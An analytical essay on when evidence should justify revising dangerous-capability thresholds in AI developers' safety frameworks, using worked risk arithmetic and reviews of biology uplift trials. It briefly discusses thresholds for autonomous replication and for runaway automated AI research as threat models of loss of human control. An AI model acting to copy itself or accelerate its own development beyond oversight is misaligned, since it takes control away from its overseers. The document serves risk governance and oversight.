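# What evidence should justify raising or lowering a dangerous-capability threshold for AI

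## Capability thresholds and why they are revised

A capability threshold is a written description of an ability that requires stronger safeguards or a halt once an AI model has it. The companies that build the most advanced models publish their thresholds in safety frameworks, which set out how they will handle severe risks. Anthropic issued the first, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI has its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has its Frontier Safety Framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, compares the frameworks of twelve companies. Nine contain capability thresholds, and all twelve contain provisions for updates.

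Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in effect since July 8, 2026, has a threshold for AI systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and use, chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. Anthropic's example of a basic background is an undergraduate degree in science or engineering.

A threshold like this rests on a threat model, which is an account of who would cause harm, by what steps, and which step a model would make easier. Here the worry is a small group that wants to do harm but lacks the know-how. The word "help" refers to uplift, which is how much better people do at a dangerous task with a model than with a stated baseline such as internet search. The baseline is easy to overlook, but it affects how high the threshold is. In the frameworks that METR compared, OpenAI measured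 help against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind against a world without generative AI. Anthropic's current threshold for novel weapons uses the best AI models of 2023. If a company replaced such a date with "today", the threshold would rise even if the rest of its wording stayed the same, because a new model would have to offer help beyond what chatbots already on the market provide.

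When a model crosses a threshold, its developer should apply safeguards, which reduce harm from the model without removing the capability. They include filters on its answers, limits on who may use it, monitoring, and security around its weights, the files needed to run a copy. The strictness of this requirement varies. OpenAI's framework, in the version METR compared, had two tiers, with safeguards required before release at the High tier and during development at the Critical tier. Anthropic at first committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate measures in place before its models reached the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. Since version 3.0, of February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to unilaterally.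 A developer can therefore also loosen a framework by changing what it must do when a model crosses a threshold, even if the threshold stays the same.

### Scores, lines and limits on risk

An evaluation tests what a model can do, using methods such as a set of expert questions, a practice network to break into, or a trial in which volunteers attempt a task with and without the model. The score is evidence about whether the model has crossed the threshold but is rarely the threshold itself, although METR notes that xAI and the start-up Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks. Anthropic dropped evaluations specified in advance in version 2.0 of its policy, in October 2024, because it reasoned that such tests may miss new risks or err on the side of caution. It asked instead for an affirmative case that a model is far enough from the threshold.

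A company must still judge whether a model's test scores mean it has crossed a threshold, and this has become harder. In February 2026, Anthropic reported in its public log of policy updates that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, and added that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). A company in this position can change its tests or how it interprets them, which may affect a release as much as rewriting the threshold would. Revising a threshold means changing its written definition, so neither of these changes counts as a revision.

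In November 2026, Anthropic changed its verdict on whether it had met its automated-research threshold, but it didn't change the threshold itself. The threshold can be met in two ways. Either a model is able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or the company "observe[s] or expect[s]" AI progress at double the baseline pace, for reasons that plausibly have a lot to do with automation, and with still greater acceleration likely to follow. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the US securities regulator on November 10 that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models, which the words "or expect" allow. A document dated one day earlier gave the company's view that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met it.

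A capability threshold also differs from a risk threshold, which sets the maximum acceptable probability of a harm of a given size. Aviation regulators use a risk threshold when they set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own safety body, explains why most AI developers use capability thresholds instead. Aviation has crash records and failure modes that engineers understand, but AI has little of either, so developers track capability as an indirect proxy for risk because it is easier to measure.

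A model can cross a capability threshold without posing the danger that the threshold is meant to indicate. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers part of the company's August 2026 report, concluded that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but that the models had plausibly crossed the automated-research threshold. Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, figures in the private version of the risk report implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, just under the threshold of 2, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking the models had not crossed it. Anthropic had to choose a specific number, even though nobody thinks danger rises sharply between 1.97 and 2.

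### Why the lines move

Companies set capability thresholds before the capabilities exist because safeguards take time to build. The Frontier Model Forum notes that protection against biological and advanced cyber risks may require resources and lead time well ahead of a release. Companies therefore have to guess which capabilities will matter and in what order they will arrive. Looking back in 2024 on one of its first thresholds, Anthropic called it an attempt to have some threshold in place while it developed a better sense of the threats. Anthropic calls its 2026 policy a "living document" and concedes in the changelog that the automated-research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize."

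Companies also revise thresholds when the wording proves ambiguous. A phrase that looked clear when no model came near the threshold can turn out to have two meanings once one does, and someone has to choose between them. Another reason for revision is that every model a company sells has passed the threshold. It then no longer distinguishes between those models, and the company needs a further one. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI makes this a requirement. A company that signs it must define risk tiers in terms of capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached.

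Anthropic had issued nine versions of its policy by July 2026, five of them that year, though not all changed a threshold. Anthropic (2026) presented version 3.0, the largest rewrite, as a result of what it had learned about the policy's benefits and shortcomings. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, citing a TechCrunch report, says the company is considering a further update to preserve human control over the development of its models.

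Standards of good conduct must allow developers to revise their thresholds, because otherwise developers would be held to guesses they made in 2023. No framework in METR's comparison proposes that thresholds never change.

### Four kinds of change

Raising a threshold lets a model become more capable before the threshold applies. Anthropic's weapons threshold, for example, is based on how much a model helps an undergraduate. Replacing the undergraduate with someone who has no scientific training would raise the threshold, because a model must do more to help a beginner than someone who already knows how to work in a laboratory.

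Lowering a threshold makes it apply sooner. For example, a threshold defined by help to an undergraduate could be redefined by help to a doctoral-level specialist, which a weaker model might already be able to provide. Under Microsoft's framework, giving a PhD-level expert some assistance with a known weapon rates as medium, meaningful uplift to a person with a science education as high, and significantly lowering the barriers for a low-skilled person as critical.

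A company can also add or remove a threshold, and Anthropic did both in October 2024. It added a threshold for AI systems that significantly advance AI development. It also changed its threshold for autonomous replication, roughly a model's ability to copy itself onto other computers and keep itself running, to a "checkpoint". Reaching the checkpoint triggers more testing and faster preparation of safeguards, rather than automatically triggering higher safety standards as the threshold did.

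The remaining kind of revision, rewording that the company presents as clarification, is the hardest to classify. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy referred to AI compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve or doubling researchers' productivity. In version 3.1, in April 2026, Anthropic chose the first meaning. In its update log, Anthropic describes this as a clearer definition that does not significantly change the substance. In the changelog inside the policy, it calls the revisions "mostly clarificatory" but says this one "involves some substantive changes".

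The choice of meaning mattered because, as Anthropic notes in the policy, doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the rate of progress. A company whose researchers had become twice as productive could therefore be over the threshold if it referred to productivity, but under it if it referred to capabilities. The April change raised the threshold only for readers who had taken the old text to be about productivity.

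In July Anthropic revised the same threshold again to address a case in which AI tools make progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but other factors slow it enough that the overall pace holds steady or falls. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold. It reasoned that the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady pace gives reason to expect progress to continue at a similar pace.

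The name a company gives to a change is a poor guide to whether it raises or lowers the threshold. A better check is to look for a model or situation, real or imagined, for which the old and new wordings give different results. If the old wording covers it and the new wording does not, the change has raised the threshold, at least for that case. If the same change lowers the threshold for another case, it has no single direction.

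### Who decides, and what the law adds

The developer mostly decides whether to revise a threshold. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, propose changes. The board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors. The trust can approve or refuse Anthropic's choice of outside reviewers, but the policy gives it no such power over the wording of a threshold. The two officers also make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate, so in practice the people who judge how close a model is to a threshold can also propose changing it.

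Anthropic promises to publish each new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on or before the day it takes effect and to record the differences in the changelog. It does not promise to give reasons for the changes, or set any standard for those reasons. Anthropic does say it will strive not to make the safety goals in a companion document, its Frontier Safety Roadmap, less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them," but the clause on policy changes contains no similar commitment. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that "the central principle is trust," since the company can change the policy's contents at any time.

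California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it defines and assesses its capability thresholds. It must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The statute does not define an adequate justification. A separate clause forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company makes them reasonably and in good faith, so a company could be penalized for lying in its justification but probably not for giving a thin or one-sided argument. Because the 30 days run from the change, a company could release a model under a new threshold before explaining the threshold to anyone.

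The EU Code of Practice is voluntary, and companies that sign it use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A signatory that updates its framework must include a changelog describing how and why, and must give the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisory body, access to the new version within days. The explanation therefore goes to a regulator who can ask questions, which is more than California provides. The Code also expects the framework as a whole to stay at least at the state of the art, but it has no test for the reasons behind a particular revision, such as what evidence a company must have before it raises a threshold.

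California's rules leave a further gap. Anthropic states in a footnote to the RSP that it handles the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. On the face of it, the company could change an RSP threshold and leave the compliance document as it is, without having to justify the change to the state. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz relays a complaint from the AI-policy advocate Nathan Calvin that the separate framework is weaker than the RSP and has no binding provisions on the models a company uses internally.

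### The same words from different motives

In May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The stated purpose in the log was "to better track the threat model of concern." The Russian technology site iXBT, in *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), called the revision a softening. By its account, the threshold used to cover models that significantly help attackers and now covers only those that can stand in for scarce human experts. Both descriptions can be true, because a threshold can fit the threat better and also be harder to reach. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that August, has a section on this revision and another on the change to the automated-research threshold. An outsider needs to know whether Anthropic made the revision to fit the threat better or came up with that reason afterward.

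Readers cannot tell why a developer revised a threshold just by comparing the old text with the new. Suppose one developer learns from biologists that the hardest step in making a certain weapon is hands-on laboratory skill, which its threshold leaves out, and rewrites the threshold around that step. A second developer sees that its next model is about to cross the old threshold and doesn't want to delay the release, so it looks for an account of the threat that would put the model below a revised threshold, and finds the same one about laboratory skill. Both publish the same new wording with the same changelog entry, and the biologists may be right in both cases.

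## What a threshold claims, and how much evidence should move it

Whether a finding about laboratory skill justifies a new threshold depends on what the old one claimed. The wording names an ability, but the reason for having it is a belief about risk. The belief is that a model with this ability, released without strong safeguards, would add more harm than people should accept. When the worry is that someone will misuse the model, the belief can take the form of a calculation:

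*added harm per year = serious attempts per year × (success rate with the model − success rate without it) × share of assisted attempts that safeguards do not stop × harm per success*

The difference in brackets is the uplift. The developer compares the result with a tolerated level, the most added harm it is prepared to accept. If the result is above that level without safeguards and below it with them, the model needs the safeguards, and the threshold should apply to it.

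### A worked example

In an invented case, 20 groups a year make a serious attempt at a biological attack. Without AI, 0.01% of attempts succeed. With a model that has the ability named in the threshold, 0.06% do. All the attacks are equally harmful, so the harm can be counted in attacks. The model adds 20 × 0.05%, or 0.01 successful attacks a year, which is one a century. If safeguards stop 90% of the assisted attempts, the model adds only 0.001 a year. Groups that are stopped can still try without the model, so the safeguards remove only the added risk. The developer tolerates 0.002 added attacks a year, so it should not release the model without safeguards but can release it with them.

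Suppose a careful trial now puts the assisted success rate at 0.03%. The unguarded risk falls to 20 × 0.02%, or 0.004, which is less than half what the developer believed. But it is still twice the tolerated level, so the threshold stays where it is. Raising it would be justified only if the trial had found that models with this ability bring the success rate to less than 0.02%, the point at which unguarded risk equals the tolerated level. The developer would therefore be wrong to raise the threshold just because it had overestimated the threat, even if it reported the trial accurately.

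A model may also change how many people attempt an attack. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general version of the formula, which multiplies attempts, success rate and harm with the model, then subtracts the same product without it. If easy help doubled the number of groups in the example to 40 and the success rates stayed the same, the model would add 40 × 0.06% − 20 × 0.01% = 0.022 attacks a year, more than twice the first estimate. A trial with volunteers could not detect a change in the number of attempts, because the organisers decide how many people take part.

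The choice of baseline can decide whether a model's added risk is within the tolerated level. If rival chatbots raise the success rate to 0.05% and the developer counts them in the baseline, the new model adds only 20 × 0.01%, or 0.002, which is within that level. Measured against a world without AI, the same model adds five times as much. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) warns of a "boiling frog" effect, in which each model adds little to the one before while the total risk keeps rising unnoticed. A developer can switch baselines without learning anything new about its model, because the switch is a choice about what to count.

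### The tolerated level

Evidence can change the estimates of attempts, success rates, safeguards and harm. It can't settle the tolerated level in the same way, because how much danger people should accept for a technology's benefits is a question of values. Other industries have answered that question very differently, and better accident statistics would not remove those differences. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a survey of limits on accidents that kill 1,000 people, in which the acceptable probability ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and country.

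If a model speeds up vaccine research more than its developer expected, the case for accepting some risk is stronger, and Koessler and colleagues agree that greater benefits can justify a less strict limit. But someone still has to decide how many expected deaths the benefit is worth, and if the developer has made that decision, it should say so.

This matters most when the estimate and the tolerated level change together. In the example, the trial lowered the estimated unguarded risk to 0.004, which was still above the tolerated level of 0.002. If the developer also raises the tolerated level to 0.005, the model falls under the limit and the threshold can go up. A changelog that cited only the trial would be accurate, but it would omit the higher tolerated level, without which the threshold could not have gone up.

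Outsiders would struggle to notice this, because AI companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm when Koessler and colleagues looked in 2024. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's framework 10% on how well it stated its risk tolerance in numbers. That framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but attaches no probability to it.

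Even a published number should be read with its scope. US rules for rocket launches used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. In 2016 a single limit of 100 in a million replaced them. The number more than tripled, but because it now covered all three hazards together, the combined limit rose only from 90 to 100 in a million.

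### From a limit on risk to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues at GovAI propose deriving capability thresholds from a stated limit on risk. The company or a regulator first sets the limit, for example that the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to do a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. The company then builds threat models and looks for the level of ability at which the estimated risk would pass the limit. In the invented example, this is whatever ability lifts the success rate to 0.02%. The threshold should describe that ability in words that testers can check.

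The method can support raising a threshold as well as lowering one. Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether an ability *could* lead to large-scale harm, and paid less attention to how likely this was. This can make a threshold too strict, because attackers may have no access to the model or society may have strengthened its defences. A developer that had ignored likelihood, and then examined it properly, could have a good reason to raise its threshold.

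However, they think estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to determine a threshold on their own, and should only inform it alongside considerations such as expert judgment. A company might even keep a threshold that its estimates suggest is too loose, because the capability has large benefits or because the company has good reason to doubt the estimates. That is reasonable given how poor the estimates are, but it leaves a developer free to trust estimates that favour loosening a threshold and distrust those that favour tightening it.

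Koessler and colleagues argue that setting the limit in advance keeps a company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable, but also gives the company a reason to produce low estimates. They suggest that regulators check the estimates, or require companies to bring in outside assessors and have different people judge different steps of an attack.

Experts surveyed in autumn 2024 were lukewarm about basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, put 98 statements to 166 experts, not all of whom answered every question. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), the approach scored 0.54, about half the score for basing capability thresholds on threat models. Private-sector participants were neutral on it, while the others were mildly in favour. A strict rule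 that a system above a risk threshold may not be deployed scored exactly zero. Participants agreed much more strongly, at 1.44, that companies may downplay risks to stay under such a threshold.

### Putting numbers in

Later researchers have tried to fill in the formula. Ziosi and colleagues describe a method that breaks an attack into steps, estimates each step for an attacker without AI, and uses a model's test scores to estimate how much the model changes each step. Researchers have applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack.

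Anterola and colleagues tried something similar for whole categories of risk. They estimated that public access to a model with the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would add about $68 billion of damage a year. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They acknowledge that they chose many of the other inputs themselves.

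This is a weak measurement because the result scales with the starting figure, and that interval alone gives a range of about $14 billion to $136 billion. But the whole range is far above $1 billion, the amount of property damage at which California's SB 53 counts an incident as catastrophic, and Anterola and colleagues compare their result with that figure. The comparison is loose because the law refers to a single incident, while their total is mostly made up of small crimes. An estimate can be wrong by a factor of five and still be good enough if the limit is further away than that. When Anterola and colleagues considered access limited to vetted users, the result was so close to $1 billion that their assumptions determined which side it fell on, and they drew no firm conclusion.

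They could not do the same for biology. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that the number of attempts per year is effectively zero. Nobody has observed a success rate for the full sequence of steps, and the number of deaths is hypothetical. Experts can estimate all of these, but they have no record to check their estimates against. A developer therefore could not look up real figures to replace the 20 attempts and the 0.01% in the invented example. For biological weapons, the formula is useful mainly because a developer using it has to say which input it has changed its mind about, and by how much.

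For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues proposed a threshold based on speed alone, which a model would cross by making AI progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. They did not try to estimate harm, because automated AI research has no precedent.

When estimates are this uncertain, a common response is to leave a margin of safety. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends such margins and erring on the side of safety, because estimates for rare catastrophes may give a very broad range instead of a clear line. The EU Code of Practice also requires a margin, which should allow for models that improve after testing, tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability, and safeguards that people get around. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave the margin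 out. How large it should be depends on how bad it would be to err in each direction.

### The burden of proof

The example has so far treated the 0.06% as known. Suppose instead that the developer thinks there is a 20% chance that the model raises the success rate to 0.06%, and an 80% chance that it gives attackers no help at all. The developer needs to know how far the 20% must fall before it may raise the threshold and drop the safeguards.

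Suppose a successful attack kills 100,000 people. If the danger is real, dropping the safeguards increases the added attacks from 0.001 to 0.01 a year, which means 900 more deaths a year on average. Suppose also that the safeguards cause nine deaths a year whether or not the danger is real, because the filters hold up medical research. Wrongly keeping the threshold then causes nine deaths a year. Wrongly loosening it causes a net 891 deaths a year (900 minus the nine avoided), which is 99 times as many.

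If *p* is the probability that the danger is real, loosening is the better choice when

*p* × 99 < (1 − *p*) × 1

which means when *p* is below 1%. At exactly 1%, the safeguards save nine lives a year on average and cost nine.

A likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence by how many times more probable that evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and 1% is odds of 1 to 99, so getting from 20% to 1% means dividing the odds by 99 ÷ 4, or about 25. The developer therefore needs evidence about 25 times more probable if the model gives no help than if the danger is real.

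One good trial would not supply that. Suppose a trial finds no uplift 95% of the time when there is none, but also misses a real effect 20% of the time. A finding of no uplift is then 0.95 ÷ 0.20, or 4.75, times as likely if the model is harmless as it is if the model provides real uplift. That finding lowers the developer's estimate of the probability of real uplift from 20% to 5%. A second trial with the same result lowers it to 1.1%, and a third to well below 1%. This assumes that the trials are independent. If they all tested the same tasks and left out the same crucial step, the second and third would add much less.

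Tightening can take less evidence than loosening. Suppose the developer has no threshold for another danger with the same costs, because it puts the chance that the danger is real at only 0.5%, or odds of 1 to 199. Reaching the 1% cutoff, or odds of 1 to 99, takes evidence of about 2 to 1. A worrying incident could provide that if it were twice as likely when the danger is real as when it isn't. A trial like the one above that did find uplift would be more than enough, at 0.80 ÷ 0.05, or 16 to 1. The amounts of evidence differ because the starting points are on opposite sides of the cutoff and at different distances from it, so the difference is not in itself a sign of bias.

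This calculation is compatible with the tolerated level, because that level is only a ceiling. With a 20% chance of real danger, the average unguarded risk is 20% of 0.01, or 0.002, which is exactly what the developer tolerates. If meeting that level were enough, any reassuring evidence at all would justify loosening. But at 20%, the safeguards still save 180 lives a year on average and lead to the loss of nine, so giving them up would be a mistake. Koessler and colleagues explain that many industries reason in a similar way. These industries set one limit above which risk is unacceptable, and a lower one above which risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", which typically means reducing it until the burden of going further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

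### When strictness is the mistake

A developer could object that a 1% cutoff makes thresholds almost impossible to loosen, and that strict thresholds also do harm. Filters that stop an attacker may also turn away someone working on a vaccine. A model that can write an exploit can also help a company find and fix the same vulnerability. Anterola and colleagues did not count this defensive benefit in their $68 billion estimate. They calculate that the figure would fall to about $31 billion if defenders' use of AI offset three quarters of the damage from common cybercrime.

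A strict threshold can also make a framework less credible. In April 2026, a month before Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons, it discussed the old wording in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which reports the model's safety tests. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic wrote that "many models already" gave significant help under a literal reading of the threshold, but that this reading did not match the risks the policy was about. Once a company says it doesn't take one threshold literally, readers have reason to wonder whether it takes the others literally.

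These are real costs, and they belong in the calculation. If the safeguards cost 90 lives a year instead of nine, wrongly loosening costs 810, only nine times as much as wrongly keeping the threshold. The cutoff rises to 10%, and the burden of proof reverses:

| Cost of wrongly loosening ÷ cost of wrongly keeping | Loosen if the chance of real danger is below | Evidence needed to loosen, starting from 20% | Evidence needed to tighten, starting from 0.5% |
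|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | none | 199 to 1 |
| 9 | 10% | 2.25 to 1 | 22 to 1 |
| 99 | 1% | 25 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 999 | 0.1% | 250 to 1 | none |

With a ratio of nine, a single trial that finds no uplift is enough to justify loosening the threshold, but tightening it requires more evidence than a single trial that finds uplift. People who disagree about a revision may therefore agree about every study and disagree only about how harmful each mistake would be.

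Nobody can simply measure the ratio. Ziosi and colleagues point out that cost-benefit analysis works poorly when uncertainty is high and harms are hard to quantify, as is true of most of the risks these thresholds cover. Koessler and colleagues treat the balance between the two kinds of error as a value judgment, and think it prudent to leave a larger margin the more serious and irreversible the harm. The Dutch nuclear industry uses a formula for this. Its limit for an accident that kills 100 people is a hundred times stricter than its limit for one that kills ten, although the accident is only ten times as deadly. The same reasoning supports a high ratio for catastrophic weapons, but not 99 specifically. Koessler and colleagues think regulators should ideally set the limits on risk, because they have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies. A developer bears the losses from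 a strict threshold, such as delayed releases and lost customers, while most of the harm from a threshold that was too loose would fall on other people.

The starting probability is also open to dispute. A developer that began at 5% instead of 20% would need evidence of only about 5 to 1 to loosen the threshold at the 1% cutoff, and one that began at 50% would need 99 to 1. A developer that picks its starting probability after seeing the trial can justify loosening the threshold with almost any result.

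The developer can use the same numbers to decide whether to act now or wait for more evidence. In the example, the chance of real danger is 5% after one reassuring trial. Keeping the safeguards for another year while a second trial runs would result in nine deaths, and dropping them for that year would result in 45 on average, so the developer should wait. If the safeguards resulted in 90 deaths a year, the developer should drop them now.

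## Uplift studies

An uplift study is meant to measure real success rates, unlike the made-up ones in the worked example. Researchers recruit volunteers who resemble the attackers in a threat model, give them all the same task, and let only some of them use an AI model. The rest work with the baseline, usually the internet without AI. If 20% succeed with the model and 10% without it, the uplift is 10 percentage points, or a ratio of 2.

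Researchers should randomly assign volunteers to work with or without the model. If volunteers chose their own group, the more technically minded might pick the AI group, and researchers would credit the model with what those people could have done anyway. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, though small groups can still differ by chance. Researchers also need to define success before the study starts, and graders shouldn't know which group a volunteer was in.

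Researchers can't responsibly ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use a proxy, a harmless task that requires some of the same skills. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory and sets out criteria for a good proxy. The task should be safe even when a beginner gets it wrong, and it should resemble something an attacker would have to do. Very few people should be able to complete it without AI, because a study can't show much uplift if most of the control group succeeds.

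Even a good proxy differs from a real attack. Volunteers get an equipped laboratory and the right supplies, which an attacker would have to obtain, but they may have less time and motivation than an attacker. Estimating how well the result applies to a real attack requires a judgment about the threat model, and the reported margin of error does not include the uncertainty in that judgment.

### The largest laboratory trial

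In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether large language models (LLMs) help beginners with laboratory work. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates and half from biological fields. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the volunteers had 39 four-hour sessions to work through five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The materials were harmless, and nobody taught the volunteers how to do the tasks.

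The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being assigned to a group, and the graders did not know who was in which group. Before the trial began, the researchers registered completing the three core tasks as the main outcome.

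Four people in the AI group succeeded (5.2%), against five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data therefore fit reasonably well with any effect from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI multiplying it by more than two and a half.

Other outcomes looked better for AI. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. In growing cells, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. The researchers also divided the work into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Because so few people finished the core tasks, Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with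 a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, describes both the lack of a significant advantage and a positive trend.

### What an estimate of 1.4 can support

In the worked example, the risk without safeguards reached the tolerated level when a model doubled the success rate from 0.01% to 0.02%. A developer with that limit would want to know whether the trial can distinguish a doubling from no uplift.

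The comparison is easiest on a logarithmic scale, where a halving and a doubling are equally far from no change and the uncertainty in a ratio roughly follows a normal curve. In natural logarithms, the interval from 0.74 to 2.62 runs from −0.30 to 0.96. Its midpoint is 0.33. A 95% interval is about 3.92 standard errors wide, so one standard error is 1.26 ÷ 3.92, or 0.32. No uplift is a ratio of 1, whose logarithm is 0, and a doubling has a logarithm of 0.69. Their distances from the midpoint are:

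*no uplift: (0.33 − 0) ÷ 0.32 = 1.03 standard errors*

*doubling: (0.69 − 0.33) ÷ 0.32 = 1.12 standard errors*

The height of a normal curve at a distance of *z* standard errors is proportional to exp(−*z*²/2), which gives 0.59 for no uplift and 0.53 for a doubling. The likelihood ratio is 0.59 ÷ 0.53, or about 1.1 in favour of no uplift. Centring the curve on the reported 1.42 instead of the midpoint, which corresponds to 1.39, makes it 1.03 in favour of a doubling. A developer that put the chance of real danger at 20% would come down to about 18.5%, when it needed to reach 1%. The estimate gives no reason to move a threshold in either direction. (The calculation treats the interval as if it came from the data alone. The statistical model also used mild prior assumptions, but these are a small matter when the ratio is so close to 1.)

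The trial is more informative about large effects. By the same method, the pooled estimate favours no uplift over a tripling by about 10 to 1. A developer whose threshold was meant for models that multiply a beginner's chances by five or ten could reasonably conclude that mid-2025 models did not do this on tasks like these.

The main outcome looks more reassuring than the pooled estimate. If AI had doubled the success rate, the AI group would rarely have had four or fewer of the nine successes. A direct calculation puts the evidence at about 2.5 to 1 for no uplift over a doubling. But three more successes among the 77 people with AI would have reduced that ratio to about 1 to 1, and the developer in the worked example needed 25 to 1.

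### Null results and statistical power

The power of a trial is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and about 75 people per group would have given them 90% power to detect that difference. The tasks were much harder than they expected. At the success rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

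With 36% power, a null result is only about 1.5 times (0.95 ÷ 0.64) as likely without uplift as with a doubling. The ratio was 4.75 for the imaginary trial in the previous section, which had 80% power. Hong and colleagues would have needed roughly 350 people in each group, or 700 in all, to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%.

A company can easily misread a null result because "significant" has two meanings. In statistics, a significant difference is one that chance would rarely produce. In a capability threshold, a model that "significantly helps" people make weapons is one that helps enough to matter. A small trial can fail to find a statistically significant difference even when the model helps that much. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) notes that developers all qualify uplift with words such as "significant", "meaningful"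 or "material" but have yet to agree on what the words mean. Until a company specifies how much uplift would matter, nobody can work out how large a trial it needs.

The Los Alamos pilot was too small to settle much. Romero-Severson and colleagues recruited ten laboratory employees who had never done this kind of work and gave them a common three-day procedure. On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 completed it, compared with one of the five with only the internet. If AI made no difference, chance would still produce a split at least this favourable to the AI group about a quarter of the time. The task was also too easy for the control group, partly because experts helped anyone who got stuck. The Boston trial's task was too hard, so both studies had little room to show a difference between the groups.

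Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that such studies should drop formal statistical tests and focus on how AI helps or fails to help. In early runs, for example, a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice told volunteers to press red buttons on machines that had none. Observations like this can improve a threat model by showing which steps AI makes easier. A developer still needs to estimate the size of the effect before it can say whether the risk exceeds a limit.

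### A clear positive result

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found strong uplift on work done entirely at a computer. They gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biosecurity questions and exercises, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose about three and a half times. Novices with AI did better than experts without it on three of the four sets that had expert results.

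The design was weaker than that of the laboratory trial. Ten people without a science background answered the written questions, which made up six of the eight sets. They alternated between working with and without AI rather than being randomly assigned. They also knew when they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried. Still, the interval is so far from 1 that luck is not a plausible explanation. AI gave no advantage on only one set. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper for that set, so a model had less to add.

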